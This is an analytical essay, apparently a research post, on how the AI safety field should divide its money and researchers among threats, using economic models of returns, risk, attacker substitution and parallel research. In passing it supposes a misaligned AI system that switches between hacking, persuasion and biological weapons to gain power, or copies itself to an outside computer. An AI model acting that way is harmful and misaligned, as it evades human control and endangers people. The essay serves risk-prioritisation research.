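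Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, aims to equalise marginal returns across its programmes. When it planned its giving for 2026, it still compared GiveWell's standard for grants with its own (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Under the isoelastic formula, returns diminish from the first dollar whenever *η* is positive. A funder that adopts this formula therefore assumes that there is no minimum scale, so it can't use the formula to find one.

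### The neglectedness rule

Under the logarithmic law, if removing a threat has weight *w* and the benefit of work on it is *w* ln *R*, the marginal return is *w*/*R*. If two threats have equal weight but one has $1 million in funding and the other has $100 million, the next dollar does 100 times as much good on the less-funded threat. That threat remains the better choice as long as it is more than 1/100 as important as the other.

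The ratio of 100 holds only for small additions. Suppose a funder has $10 million to give. Spending it on the threat that has $1 million raises the total to 11 times its old level, for a benefit of ln 11, or 2.4. Spending it on the other threat raises the total by a tenth, for a benefit of ln 1.1, or 0.095. The benefit is still larger for the neglected threat, but by a factor of 25 rather than 100.

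Funders also have to decide whether *R* should count annual spending or all spending to date. In a report on the social value of research spending, Open Philanthropy noted that when ideas get harder to find, the ideas from one more researcher-year are roughly inversely proportional to the total researcher-years so far. If the hundredth researcher-year yields 1/100 of an idea, the two-hundredth yields 1/200. So a threat with a small current budget isn't necessarily neglected. Suppose one threat has received $10 million a year for 20 years and an equally important one got its first $50 million this year. By annual budget the older threat looks five times as neglected, but by total spending the newer one offers four times the marginal return.

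The rule also depends on the two threats starting with equally easy problems. A threat might have attracted little money because experts looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

### What happened to fields that grew

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. For example, it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep chip density doubling at the same rate.

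The result depends on measuring progress in percentages, a standard that a commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned. By that standard, going from a thousand components to two thousand is the same progress as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many components. In AI safety, equal percentage gains would instead get smaller in absolute terms. Halving a 40% risk three times would remove 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5, so returns could be constant in percentage terms but diminishing in percentage points.

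Returns also fall more slowly in some subjects than in others. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software probably improves faster, in percentage terms, than the required research effort grows. A study of semiconductors from the 1970s onwards covers an industry that was already large, so it provides little evidence about the first hundred people to work on a problem.

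In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including small fields. They found that the most-cited papers become harder to displace as a field publishes more. The correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

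They theorize that readers with too many papers to judge fall back on well-known ones, and that new ideas arriving together compete for attention, so none of them spreads. They also measured how often a new paper is disruptive in Wu, Wang and Evans's sense, meaning that it replaces earlier work instead of developing it. The last column below is their estimated share of highly disruptive papers (the top 5% on this measure) multiplied by the number of papers published.

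| Papers a year | Disruptive share | Highly disruptive share | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers still grows with the field. The first tenfold increase in the field's size adds 272 and the second adds 240, close to the equal steps that the logarithmic law predicts. The agreement is only rough, since rounding alone could change the second figure by about 50 in either direction.

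Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes. Fields usually grow as they age, and an older field may have settled ideas regardless of its size, although size still made a difference after they controlled for the passage of time. It is also unclear where AI safety belongs in the table. The incomplete conference count of 999 safety papers for 2026 would put it at the small end, where new ideas have a good chance. But many of those papers compete for the attention of machine-learning researchers generally, and artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects in the data.

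Neither study can show what happens when many researchers join a field for reasons unrelated to its prospects, but the collapse of the Soviet Union came close to testing this. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, describes how Soviet and Western mathematics had developed separately for decades under state censorship. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. More than 1,000 of them emigrated, about 30% to the United States, according to a summary by the NBER (2012), an American economic research organisation. Some American specialities suddenly gained many newcomers, while others barely changed.

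American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet specialities became less productive. They were less likely to write a "home run" paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to a less prestigious institution or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased total output. The Americans did encounter new ideas, but university posts, journal pages and the attention of other mathematicians were limited.

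This is some of the best evidence for the neglectedness rule for a funder choosing between a crowded speciality and an empty one, because the newcomers had not chosen their specialities with the American market in mind. It applies less well to a field that is gaining jobs as well as people. AI safety can pay for new jobs with new money, but it can't so easily increase the time AI developers and legislators have to read its results.

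### Easy problems, duplicated work and waiting

Returns can fall because researchers have already solved the easy problems, because several are doing the same work, or because one step has to wait for another. All three make a larger field look less productive per person, but they have different implications for how to divide researchers among threats.

As a field solves its easy problems, returns fall permanently, by an amount that depends on all the work done so far. Better coordination would not reverse this. Open Philanthropy used an estimate from Bloom and colleagues, based on American data from 1930 to 2015, that new ideas become about five times as hard to find each time productivity doubles. Moving to another threat helps only if its easy problems differ from those already solved.

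Researchers duplicate more of each other's work when more of them are working at the same time. Two groups that independently write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge. Open Philanthropy modeled this by assuming that progress in a given year rises with the 0.75th power of research effort, so doubling the effort raises that year's progress by 68%. It was unsure of the exponent and thought any value from 0.4 to 1 could be right, which puts the gain from doubling between 32% and 100%. Researchers can reduce duplication by talking to one another. Spreading them over more threats also reduces it, since somebody working on biological misuse is unlikely to repeat an experiment on loss of control.

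Waiting is harder to avoid, because some steps in research can't start until others finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than waiting has. He also points out that economists have barely studied how far people can divide research among themselves.

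Suppose that solving a threat takes 300 person-years of work that people can do in parallel, plus eight one-year steps that must be done in order. Ten people would need about 31 years, and 20 people about 15. With 39 people it takes eight years, and adding more people doesn't shorten that.

Now suppose there are two such threats. A field of 78 people takes 16 years to solve both if everyone works on one and then the other, but only eight if it divides its people equally. A field of 20 people should concentrate instead. It then solves the first threat after about 15 years and the second after 31, whereas dividing its people would leave both unsolved until year 31. Here a small field has a good reason to concentrate even if progress requires no minimum number of people, because its speed is limited by how many people it has rather than by waiting.

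Alignment researchers disagree about how much of their work must be done in sequence. Many people can run experiments on existing models at the same time. But a new theory of how a mind comes to have goals may need a series of insights, each of which takes years and depends on the last, and starting that kind of work early helps more than adding people to it.

### When nobody knows the minimum

The neglectedness rule can fail below a minimum scale. If the only useful project on a threat costs $50 million, raising the threat's funding from $1 million to $2 million achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt's derivation doesn't cover this case, because he excluded areas where one discovery is worth far more than the rest and returns would jump when it was made. For those areas he suggested a different model, with a single problem of unknown difficulty, and argued that the *expected* benefit of working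 on it is often still roughly logarithmic.

To see why, suppose that a problem needs some minimum sum *m*, that any smaller sum achieves nothing, and that *m* lies somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion. If every doubling within that range is equally likely to contain *m*, the chance that a budget of *R* million dollars is enough is

ln *R* / ln 1,000.

The range from $1 million to $1 billion contains about ten doublings, so each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Success actually depends on reaching a threshold, but nobody knows where it is, and averaging over its possible positions gives a smooth curve with diminishing returns above $1 million. If $100 million is available for two equally important threats of this kind, spending it all on one gives a 67% chance of solving that threat. Spending $50 million on each gives a 57% chance per threat,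 or an average of 1.13 threats solved instead of 0.67.

Cotton-Barratt conjectured that people who know the benefit of solving each problem, but not how hard it is, should work on all of the problems and divide their resources in proportion to those benefits. He had no proof, but this advice is nearly the opposite of the dilution argument, and it holds even if every problem requires a minimum amount of effort.

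The reply depends on how little the planner knows about *m*, the minimum. Suppose someone shows that *m* is at least $50 million, so it lies between $50 million and $1 billion. Spending $100 million on one threat then has a 23% chance of success, while splitting it equally between two has none. Suppose instead that the planner's best guess for *m* is $100 million, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the planner gives two-to-one odds that the guess is right to within a factor of 7, the expected return on each extra dollar rises only until spending reaches about $2 million, then falls. If the same odds apply to a factor of 1.65, it rises until about $78 million. The dilution argument therefore requires knowing *m* fairly precisely, or at least knowing that it can't be small.

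For some activities, people know how much money or work is needed. A funder with $100,000 knows it can't pay for another $1.9 million biology trial, so averaging over possible prices doesn't improve the expected return on its grant. The same funder knows much less about how many person-years it would take to find out whether a model is hiding its goals, so a small grant for that work may still have a good expected return.

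## How work on one threat changes the value of work on another

Efforts against different threats can affect each other's value. Preventing an engineered pandemic is worth less if an AI system then escapes control, and a terrorist who finds one route blocked may try another. Some research also helps against several threats at once. The second premise of the dilution argument, however, is that these efforts are separate, so a person working on one threat does little for the others. Adding up the benefits of work on each threat, as in the allocation problem, relies on a similar assumption.

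### Risks that multiply

Suppose humanity faces several independent catastrophes, any one of which would be final. If catastrophe *i* has probability *r*ᵢ, the chance of avoiding them all is

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃) …

If two independent catastrophes each have a 50% risk, the chance of avoiding both is 25%. Removing one risk raises it to 50%, and removing the other raises it to 100%. The first removal adds less because half the time the other catastrophe would still happen. With five such risks, the chance starts at about 3% and doubles with each removal, so the first adds 3 percentage points and the last adds 50. This favours covering every threat, provided the field can remove them all. If it removes only two of the five, the chance rises to just 12.5%.

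Now suppose the two risks are 80% and 10%, which gives an 18% chance of avoiding both. Cutting the larger risk by ten points adds nine points to that chance. Cutting the smaller one by ten points eliminates it but adds only two, because the other catastrophe will probably happen anyway. If a ten-point cut takes the same effort for either risk, the field should work only on the larger one until it has also fallen to 10%.

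Both results follow from the rule that the value of reducing one risk equals the size of the reduction multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. People who study a single threat can easily forget the second factor. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) counts neglecting background risk among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of reducing existential risk.

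Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget among risks when the chances of surviving each one multiply. They assumed that the chance of surviving risk *i* is *s*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the chance without any spending, *v*ᵢ is the money spent on it and *a*ᵢ is how much each dollar raises the chance. The first dollars should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of *s*ᵢ to *a*ᵢ. In their example, the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

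Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of terms ln(1 + *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ), where *c*ᵢ is *s*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ. This is the curve from the earlier example of concentration without a threshold, with equal weights and a different constant for each threat. So even if every dollar cuts a risk by the same amount, multiplication produces diminishing returns, which are a reason to spread money among similar risks. If a field can take a total of 40 percentage points off two risks of 50%, taking all 40 off one gives a 45% chance of survival, while taking 20 off each gives 49%.

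Elga and colleagues also asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, people spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when told how much full funding would multiply the chance of surviving each risk. The participants were laypeople, so professional funders might do better, but they could be making the same mistake if they split money evenly because it feels prudent.

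Multiplying survival chances matters much less when every risk is small. In a forum discussion of the paper, Elga compared risks with survival chances of 90% and 99%. Cutting the larger risk by a small amount raises overall survival by only 10% more than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. Someone who puts the risk from each AI threat below 10% can therefore add up the benefits, as in the allocation problem, without much error.

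The size of the risks also affects when a second threat is worth covering. On the S-shaped curve with *k* at 100, and with benefits added, a second equal threat was worth covering once the budget reached 141 people. If the threats are independent and the goal is to survive both, that threshold falls to about 118 people when each risk is 50%, but only to about 138 when each is 10%. Multiplying the chances of survival weakens the case for concentrating, but a budget well below efficient scale should still go to one threat.

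These results assume that the risks are independent. If two 50% risks occurred in the same half of possible futures, perhaps because both depend on the same weakness, removing only one would achieve nothing. If the two could never happen together, removing either would add 50 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, whether or not the other had been removed.

Many AI harms aren't final either. A cyberattack that closes hospitals for a month does not make preventing a pandemic pointless, so for such harms, adding the benefits of preventing each one is more accurate. Addressing every threat may also cost too much. *Averting catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) found that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even when averting each one would be worth its cost on its own.

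### The weakest link and the best shot

Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a shared good add up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two kinds of good for which they don't. With a *weakest-link* good, the result depends on the lowest contribution. If each household in a village builds a stretch of flood wall, for example, the lowest stretch determines whether the village floods. With a *best-shot* good, the result depends on the highest contribution, as when the households dig for water and only one of them has to find it.

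Efforts to keep dangerous AI models away from criminals are limited by the company with the weakest safeguards. If five companies have models that could help someone make a virus, a criminal needs access to only one. The same holds for models that can break into computers. But a hospital's own defences mostly protect that hospital, so each additional hospital defended adds to the total benefit.

Loss of control combines both kinds of problem. Finding a reliable way to align AI systems is a best-shot problem if other developers can copy the method. Getting every developer to use it is a weakest-link problem, since one careless company might cause a disaster. Preventing a small group from seizing power may be closer to a best-shot problem, because the attempt could fail if a single strong institution, such as an army, refused to cooperate.

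For a weakest-link problem with four equally important parts, dividing 100 people equally gives a protection level of 25, while putting them all on one part gives zero. For a best-shot problem, a single large effort gives 100 and an even split gives 25. That comparison assumes effort reliably produces results. If four teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding an alignment method, there is a 59% chance that at least one succeeds, so a single large team would need more than a 59% chance of success to be the better choice.

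The weakest-link case is the hardest for a small field. Suppose each of the four parts of the wall needs at least 50 people. A field of 100 could finish two parts, but water would come in through the other two. If it spread its people evenly across all four, it would finish none. The field has to recruit, get others to build the missing parts, or reduce the number of parts. For example, merging AI development into fewer projects, as Brundage considered, would reduce the number of companies whose safeguards have to hold.

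Hirshleifer also concluded that people are less likely to neglect a weakest-link good than an ordinary shared good, and more likely to neglect a best-shot one. A villager who neglects the wall endangers everyone, including themselves, but one who doesn't dig can hope that a neighbour will. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in experiments. AI companies may likewise wait for a competitor to pay for basic alignment research, which is a reason for donors to fund it. Companies may have less reason to maintain safeguards than villagers have to maintain the wall, because a company that cuts corners may expect other people to bear most of the harm.

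### Attackers who switch routes

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared the best defences against chance events, such as floods, with the best defences against terrorists, who can look for the weakest point. They assumed that every dollar spent on a site reduces the damage there by a constant amount. Under that assumption, the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is a chance event, but spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites if an attacker chooses the target.

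Suppose a group could use AI for either a biological attack or a cyberattack, each equally harmful and each with a 50% chance of success. The defender can reduce these chances by a total of 40 percentage points. Using all 40 against the biological attack lowers its chance of success to 10% but leaves the cyberattack at 50%, while an even split lowers both to 30%. A group that chooses its attack at random succeeds 30% of the time in either case. A group that chooses the less defended attack succeeds 50% of the time against the concentrated defence, the same as with no defence, and 30% of the time against the even split.

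The even split helps only if small efforts still work. If half the budget is below the minimum scale on both routes, splitting it leaves the attacker's chance of success at 50% on each. The attacker then succeeds as often as against a defence concentrated on one route, and only a larger budget changes the result.

Airport security is the best-studied example of switching. The United States installed metal detectors at its airports in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that terrorists replaced hijackings about one for one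 with other complex attacks, such as kidnappings. A kidnapping may do less harm than a hijacking, so the detectors may still have saved lives.

A later review pooled several such studies and found that attacks other than hijackings rose after airport security improved, according to a summary on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website. The effect on all attacks combined was not statistically significant. Public Safety Canada, a government department, warned in its summary of the research that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

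Defence can also change how hard an attacker tries, in either direction. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, showed that when a target is better defended, an attacker may put in more effort to compensate for the lower chance of success, or less because the attack is no longer worthwhile.

Defending against one threat can push attackers toward another, and how much this matters for AI safety depends on who the attackers are. A group that wants mass deaths might switch from releasing a virus to attacking the power grid. A ransomware gang wants money, so better network security at companies is unlikely to push it into biological attacks. It is more likely to switch from one company's AI model to another's, which is a reason to spread safeguards across companies but not across threat types. Routes need little defence if no attacker can use them or none wants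 to, so intelligence about attackers can reduce the number of threats a small field has to cover.

A misaligned AI system that was trying to gain power could itself switch between hacking, persuasion and biological weapons. Some of the standard threat types would then be options for the same attacker, so concentrating on one would be risky. Other failures, such as a system misunderstanding an instruction and deleting a database, are closer to chance events, and Golany and colleagues' case for concentrating holds for those.

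### Work that serves several threats

Spillovers are benefits that work on one threat brings to another. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) keeps them from thieves, whether they want to make a virus or break into banks. It might also stop an AI system from copying itself to an outside computer. Interpretability researchers could look for hidden goals or dangerous knowledge, and an incident reporting system can collect reports of every kind of accident.

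Suppose each threat needs *m* people and a fraction *s* of their work would be the same for any threat. If the field does the shared part only once, covering *n* threats takes

*m*[*s* + *n*(1 − *s*)]

people instead of *nm*. When half the work is shared, four threats need 2.5*m* people, not 4*m*. With the 1,100 workers counted in 2025, an even split among four threat types then fails only if *m* is above 440, compared with 275 when nothing is shared. Sharing fixed costs, such as the price of testing software, is one way to get this saving.

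No one has measured *s*, but a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives some idea of how experts value shared work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to assess 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area in the subjects they knew, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. These ratings appear in the table as importance and tractability.

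| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 |
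| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two ratings. The first seven areas in the table are among their top 15. Five of those seven could serve several threats, all except the evaluations for particular weapons and for cyberattacks. So a field that followed the ranking would cover several threats without giving each a separate programme.

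The exact ranking is unreliable because so few people rated each area. Only three people rated the importance of the weapons evaluations, and if one of them had scored it a point lower, that area would have dropped from second place to fifth. Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects, and the survey left out policy research.

The last two rows complicate the argument from spillovers. Security protects against many threats, but the respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that such work probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. The AI security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which rated shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response as the most cost-effective priorities, but said the most important ones tend to need action by governments or large institutions.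 Work that helps against many threats can therefore have a large minimum scale too. A small field might then have good reason to concentrate on security rather than on one type of threat.

### When shared work fits no threat well

General work may help with every threat without helping much with any. For example, a general test of reasoning can't show whether a beginner with an AI assistant can grow human cells. Studying that question took a laboratory and 153 participants. Zhuang and Bier similarly criticized "all-hazards" planning, which looks for protections that work in any emergency. They wrote that it tends to focus more on responding to disasters than on preventing them, and that it does not explicitly consider how terrorists will react.

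The survey partly supports this objection. Every area in the domain-specific evaluations category ranked in the top 30 of the 105, while general theories of how neural networks learn ranked near the bottom. But respondents rated tractability by the prospect of measurable progress within two years, which put slow theoretical work at a disadvantage. They also rated general evaluation methods highly, so they didn't reject all general work.

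How closely shared work must fit each threat to be better than specialised work depends on how benefit grows with effort. Suppose 100 people can either specialise in one of four equal threats or do shared work that is worth a fraction *q* of specialised work on each. With constant returns, the shared work is better if *q* is above 25%. If benefit rises with the square root of effort, the threshold falls to about 6%. On the S-shaped curve with *k* at 100, it is about 38%, because poorly fitting work amounts to a small effort on each threat, and small efforts achieve little on that curve. Someone who believes in a high minimum scale should therefore require a closer fit before relying on spillovers.

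Relying on shared work also makes failures more likely to coincide. If companies use the same monitoring method for biological and cyber misuse, a way around it may allow both kinds of misuse. Separate methods are less likely to fail together, but they take more work to develop.

Spillovers can be harmful too. One respondent to the survey worried that research on forecasting new capabilities might help developers produce dangerous ones. Others noted that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with ordinary surveillance tools, and suggested that funders favour monitoring outside direct government control. Without that precaution, work on preventing loss of control could make it easier for a government to watch its opponents, and so increase the risk of concentrated power.

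## Small first efforts when the main threat is unknown

The allocation problem assumed that the planner decides once and cannot learn along the way. A real field can put a few people on a threat, see what they find and decide later whether to send more. A *seed effort* is a small effort meant to keep an option open or to find out whether a threat deserves more, and nobody expects it to solve the problem by itself. In the village with the fire pump, one volunteer who checks the hill for cracks in the ground can't stop a landslide, but she may be the most useful person in the village if her report determines where the other eleven go.

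The dilution argument's third premise is that an effort below some minimum scale achieves little or nothing. That premise concerns efforts meant to solve a problem, so it doesn't apply to the volunteer on the hill. Her work is worth doing if her findings could change what the village does next, or if the village would lose some option without her.

### A year of looking before choosing

Suppose that 100 people have three years to work on five possible threats. Only one threat will turn out to be real, and at the start all five are equally likely. If *x* person-years have gone into the real threat by the end, the chance of success is *x*²/(*x*² + 100²), the S-shaped curve from before. The numbers here and in the other examples below are invented.

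| Plan | Person-years on the real threat | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one threat for three years | 300 or 0 | 0.18 |
| Equal split among all five | 60 | 0.26 |
| Equal split among three | 100 or 0 | 0.30 |
| One year on all five, then two years on the favourite | 220 or 20 | 0.43 |

If everyone works on one threat, the field has a 90% chance of success if it chose correctly, but it chooses correctly only one time in five. In the last plan, the field puts 20 people on each threat for a year, then moves everyone to the threat that looks most likely to be real. The figure of 0.43 assumes that this second choice is right half the time.

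Twenty person-years of work on the real threat gives less than a 4% chance of solving it. Judged as attempts at a solution, all five first-year efforts are the kind of small effort that proponents of the dilution argument warn against, but the plan that includes them does best.

The advantage comes entirely from what the field learns. If it learns nothing in the first year, the favourite is right 20% of the time and the plan yields only 0.20. The plan overtakes the five-way split once the favourite is right about 29% of the time, and the three-way split at about 33%. A modest improvement in identifying the real threat, from one chance in five to about one in three, is therefore enough to match or beat both splits.

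A second year of looking would leave only one year to work on the favoured threat, and the chance of success would drop to 0.40 if the field learned nothing more. The extra year is worthwhile only if it lets the field pick the right threat more than 56% of the time.

The example favours learning in one respect, because it assumes that exactly one threat is real. If three of the five were real, moving everyone to one of them would leave the other two with 20 person-years each.

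### How little can be worth spending

Not everyone has to spend the first year looking for the real threat. Suppose ten people, two per threat, study the threats for a year while the other 90 start work on one picked at random. Everyone then moves to the threat the ten think most likely. If the ten are right half the time, the chance of success is 0.46. This is higher than when all 100 people spend the year looking, because the 90 may already have spent a year working on the right threat. The ten need to be right only about 29% of the time for this plan to match the three-way split.

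Whether a field can spare ten people depends on the size of the effort they leave. Taking ten person-years from an effort of 300 lowers its chance of success by less than a percentage point, while taking them from an effort of 60 lowers it by more than six points, because the smaller effort is still on the steep part of the curve. A field therefore loses the least by starting seed efforts when it has already concentrated its work.

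The minimum size of a seed effort depends on the question it has to answer. One person can spend a few months reading about a threat and interviewing specialists, and may discover that a feared attack doesn't work. The trial of AI assistance in the biology laboratory cost $1.9 million, and its result was still imprecise. A seed effort with a tenth of that budget could not have run the trial, but it could have worked out what a trial would cost, or kept two people familiar with the subject until someone else funded one.

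A planner can test a proposed small first effort by asking which later decision it would affect and what finding would change that decision. If the field would do the same thing whatever the effort found, and could hire equally good people later, it should not assign even two people now.

### What it costs to move people

The staged plan assumed that 80 people could switch subjects immediately without losing anything. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far new papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work, and found that the further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages and funding arrangements, including among researchers who turned to COVID-19. A small field probably can't avoid the penalty just by moving its junior staff.

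In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how much money it takes to persuade scientists to change research topics. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, sometimes invites applications on a topic it has chosen, typically with $2 million to $3 million available per invitation. Myers compared the topics of 453 such invitations from 2006 to 2009 with scientists' past publications to see how similarity and money affected who applied.

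Similarity mattered much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. In an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a qualitatively small difference, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published version gives no figure, only the phrase "a substantial amount of funding".

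A million dollars a year is the price of attracting an established scientist who has other grants to apply for. Redirecting 80 people at that price would be absurd, but an AI safety organisation can reassign its own employees, though some may leave. Myers also found that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Neither study measures the fraction of effort lost when people move, which the example depends on. If 30% of the last two years' work is lost, the favourite ends up with 160 person-years instead of 220, and the chance of success falls from 0.43 to 0.38. (It falls only to 0.39 if the 20 people already working on the favourite lose nothing.) The favourite then has to be right about 38% of the time, not 33%, for the staged plan to match the three-way split. If it is right half the time, the staged plan stays ahead until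 about 53% of the later work is lost, so losses from moving would have to be severe to undo the benefit of learning, at least with two years left after the move.

A growing field can avoid some of the disruption of changing focus by leaving its experienced people where they are and sending recruits to work on the threat that seems most important. This works better if a small group is already working on that threat, because the recruits then have somebody to learn from.

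### Several methods for one goal

A field that has settled on a single threat still has to choose among methods. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson recommended that the US Air Force start several competing projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. He thought the case for this was clearest when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design would be best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

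Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then have a 40% chance of showing that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and will still work but needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and develop a good design if there is one.

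The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month until the fighter is ready, the cost of delay that Nelson assumed.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 | $146.1 million |

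A second prototype pays for itself even if delay costs nothing, because it makes the air force less likely to be stuck with a poor design. When the cost of delay is included, building three at once is best. Scherer added an option that Nelson didn't consider, which is to build prototypes one at a time and stop at the first good one. This is the cheapest plan if a month of delay costs less than about $500,000, so the main reason to build prototypes in parallel is to save time.

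Scherer's earlier calculations covered plans that combine the two. In one case, each project had a 5% chance of success and the planner wanted a 95% chance that at least one would succeed within six periods. The cheapest schedule started 6 projects in the first period and more in each later period, reaching 17 in the last, because an early success would make the later projects unnecessary.

The American atomic bomb programme is a famous example of parallel work. It had one goal, but in 1942 it was supporting five methods of producing the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer reports that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two that looked best, but less than a year later the programme cancelled its centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable. The other four methods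 went into production. The programme also pursued two bomb designs until the end of the war, one using uranium and the other plutonium.

The bomb programme is therefore a precedent for concentrating on one goal while trying several ways of reaching it. In the terms used earlier, it concentrated on one threat and spread its effort across several research agendas. It also had the resources to build each method at full scale, which a field of about a thousand people may not have.

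Nelson's calculation justifies trying several approaches to alignment more directly than it justifies working on several types of threat. Once the air force has one good fighter design, it can abandon the others, but a field that prevents loss of control still has to worry about engineered pandemics.

### Working before the field grows

The value of a small effort also depends on how much work other people will do later. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 25% a year will do about 3,800 person-years of work over the next 3 years and about 110,000 over the next 15. Suppose two equally important threats each get the same share of this work, but one arrives in 3 years and the other in 15. If returns are logarithmic, an extra person-year is worth about 29 times as much on the early threat, because it adds to a much smaller total.

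Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied this reasoning to the date at which AI reaches roughly human level. He called arrival within 20 years "soon" and arrival in the following 50 "later". The value of a little extra work on the soon problem, divided by its value on the later problem, is the product of three ratios:

[*p*(soon)/*p*(later)] × [*n*(soon)/*n*(later)] × [*r*(later)/*r*(soon)].

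Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total resources the problem will have received by the time somebody needs the solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable.

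That calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much others do later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, attention to a problem grows exponentially, and a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost later. The value of work on the soon problem relative to work on the later one is then the ratio of probabilities, 0.22, times the ratio of past work on the later problem to past work on the soon one, which had a median estimate of 3. The result is 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable.

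These estimates came from between five and eight colleagues, who disagreed widely. Their estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Replacing the median of 10 with 1.4 reduces the first result from 3.3 to about 0.5, so Cotton-Barratt was right to draw modest conclusions. He thought that neither problem was better to work on by several orders of magnitude, and suggested "a portfolio of separate efforts" rather than ignoring one or looking for a single strategy that suited both.

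Cotton-Barratt also concluded that work on the later problem was useful mainly because it would attract more attention and work. Such a seed effort can be small because a bigger field will have time to finish the work. But if a threat may arrive before the field has grown, the people available now have to attempt a solution themselves.

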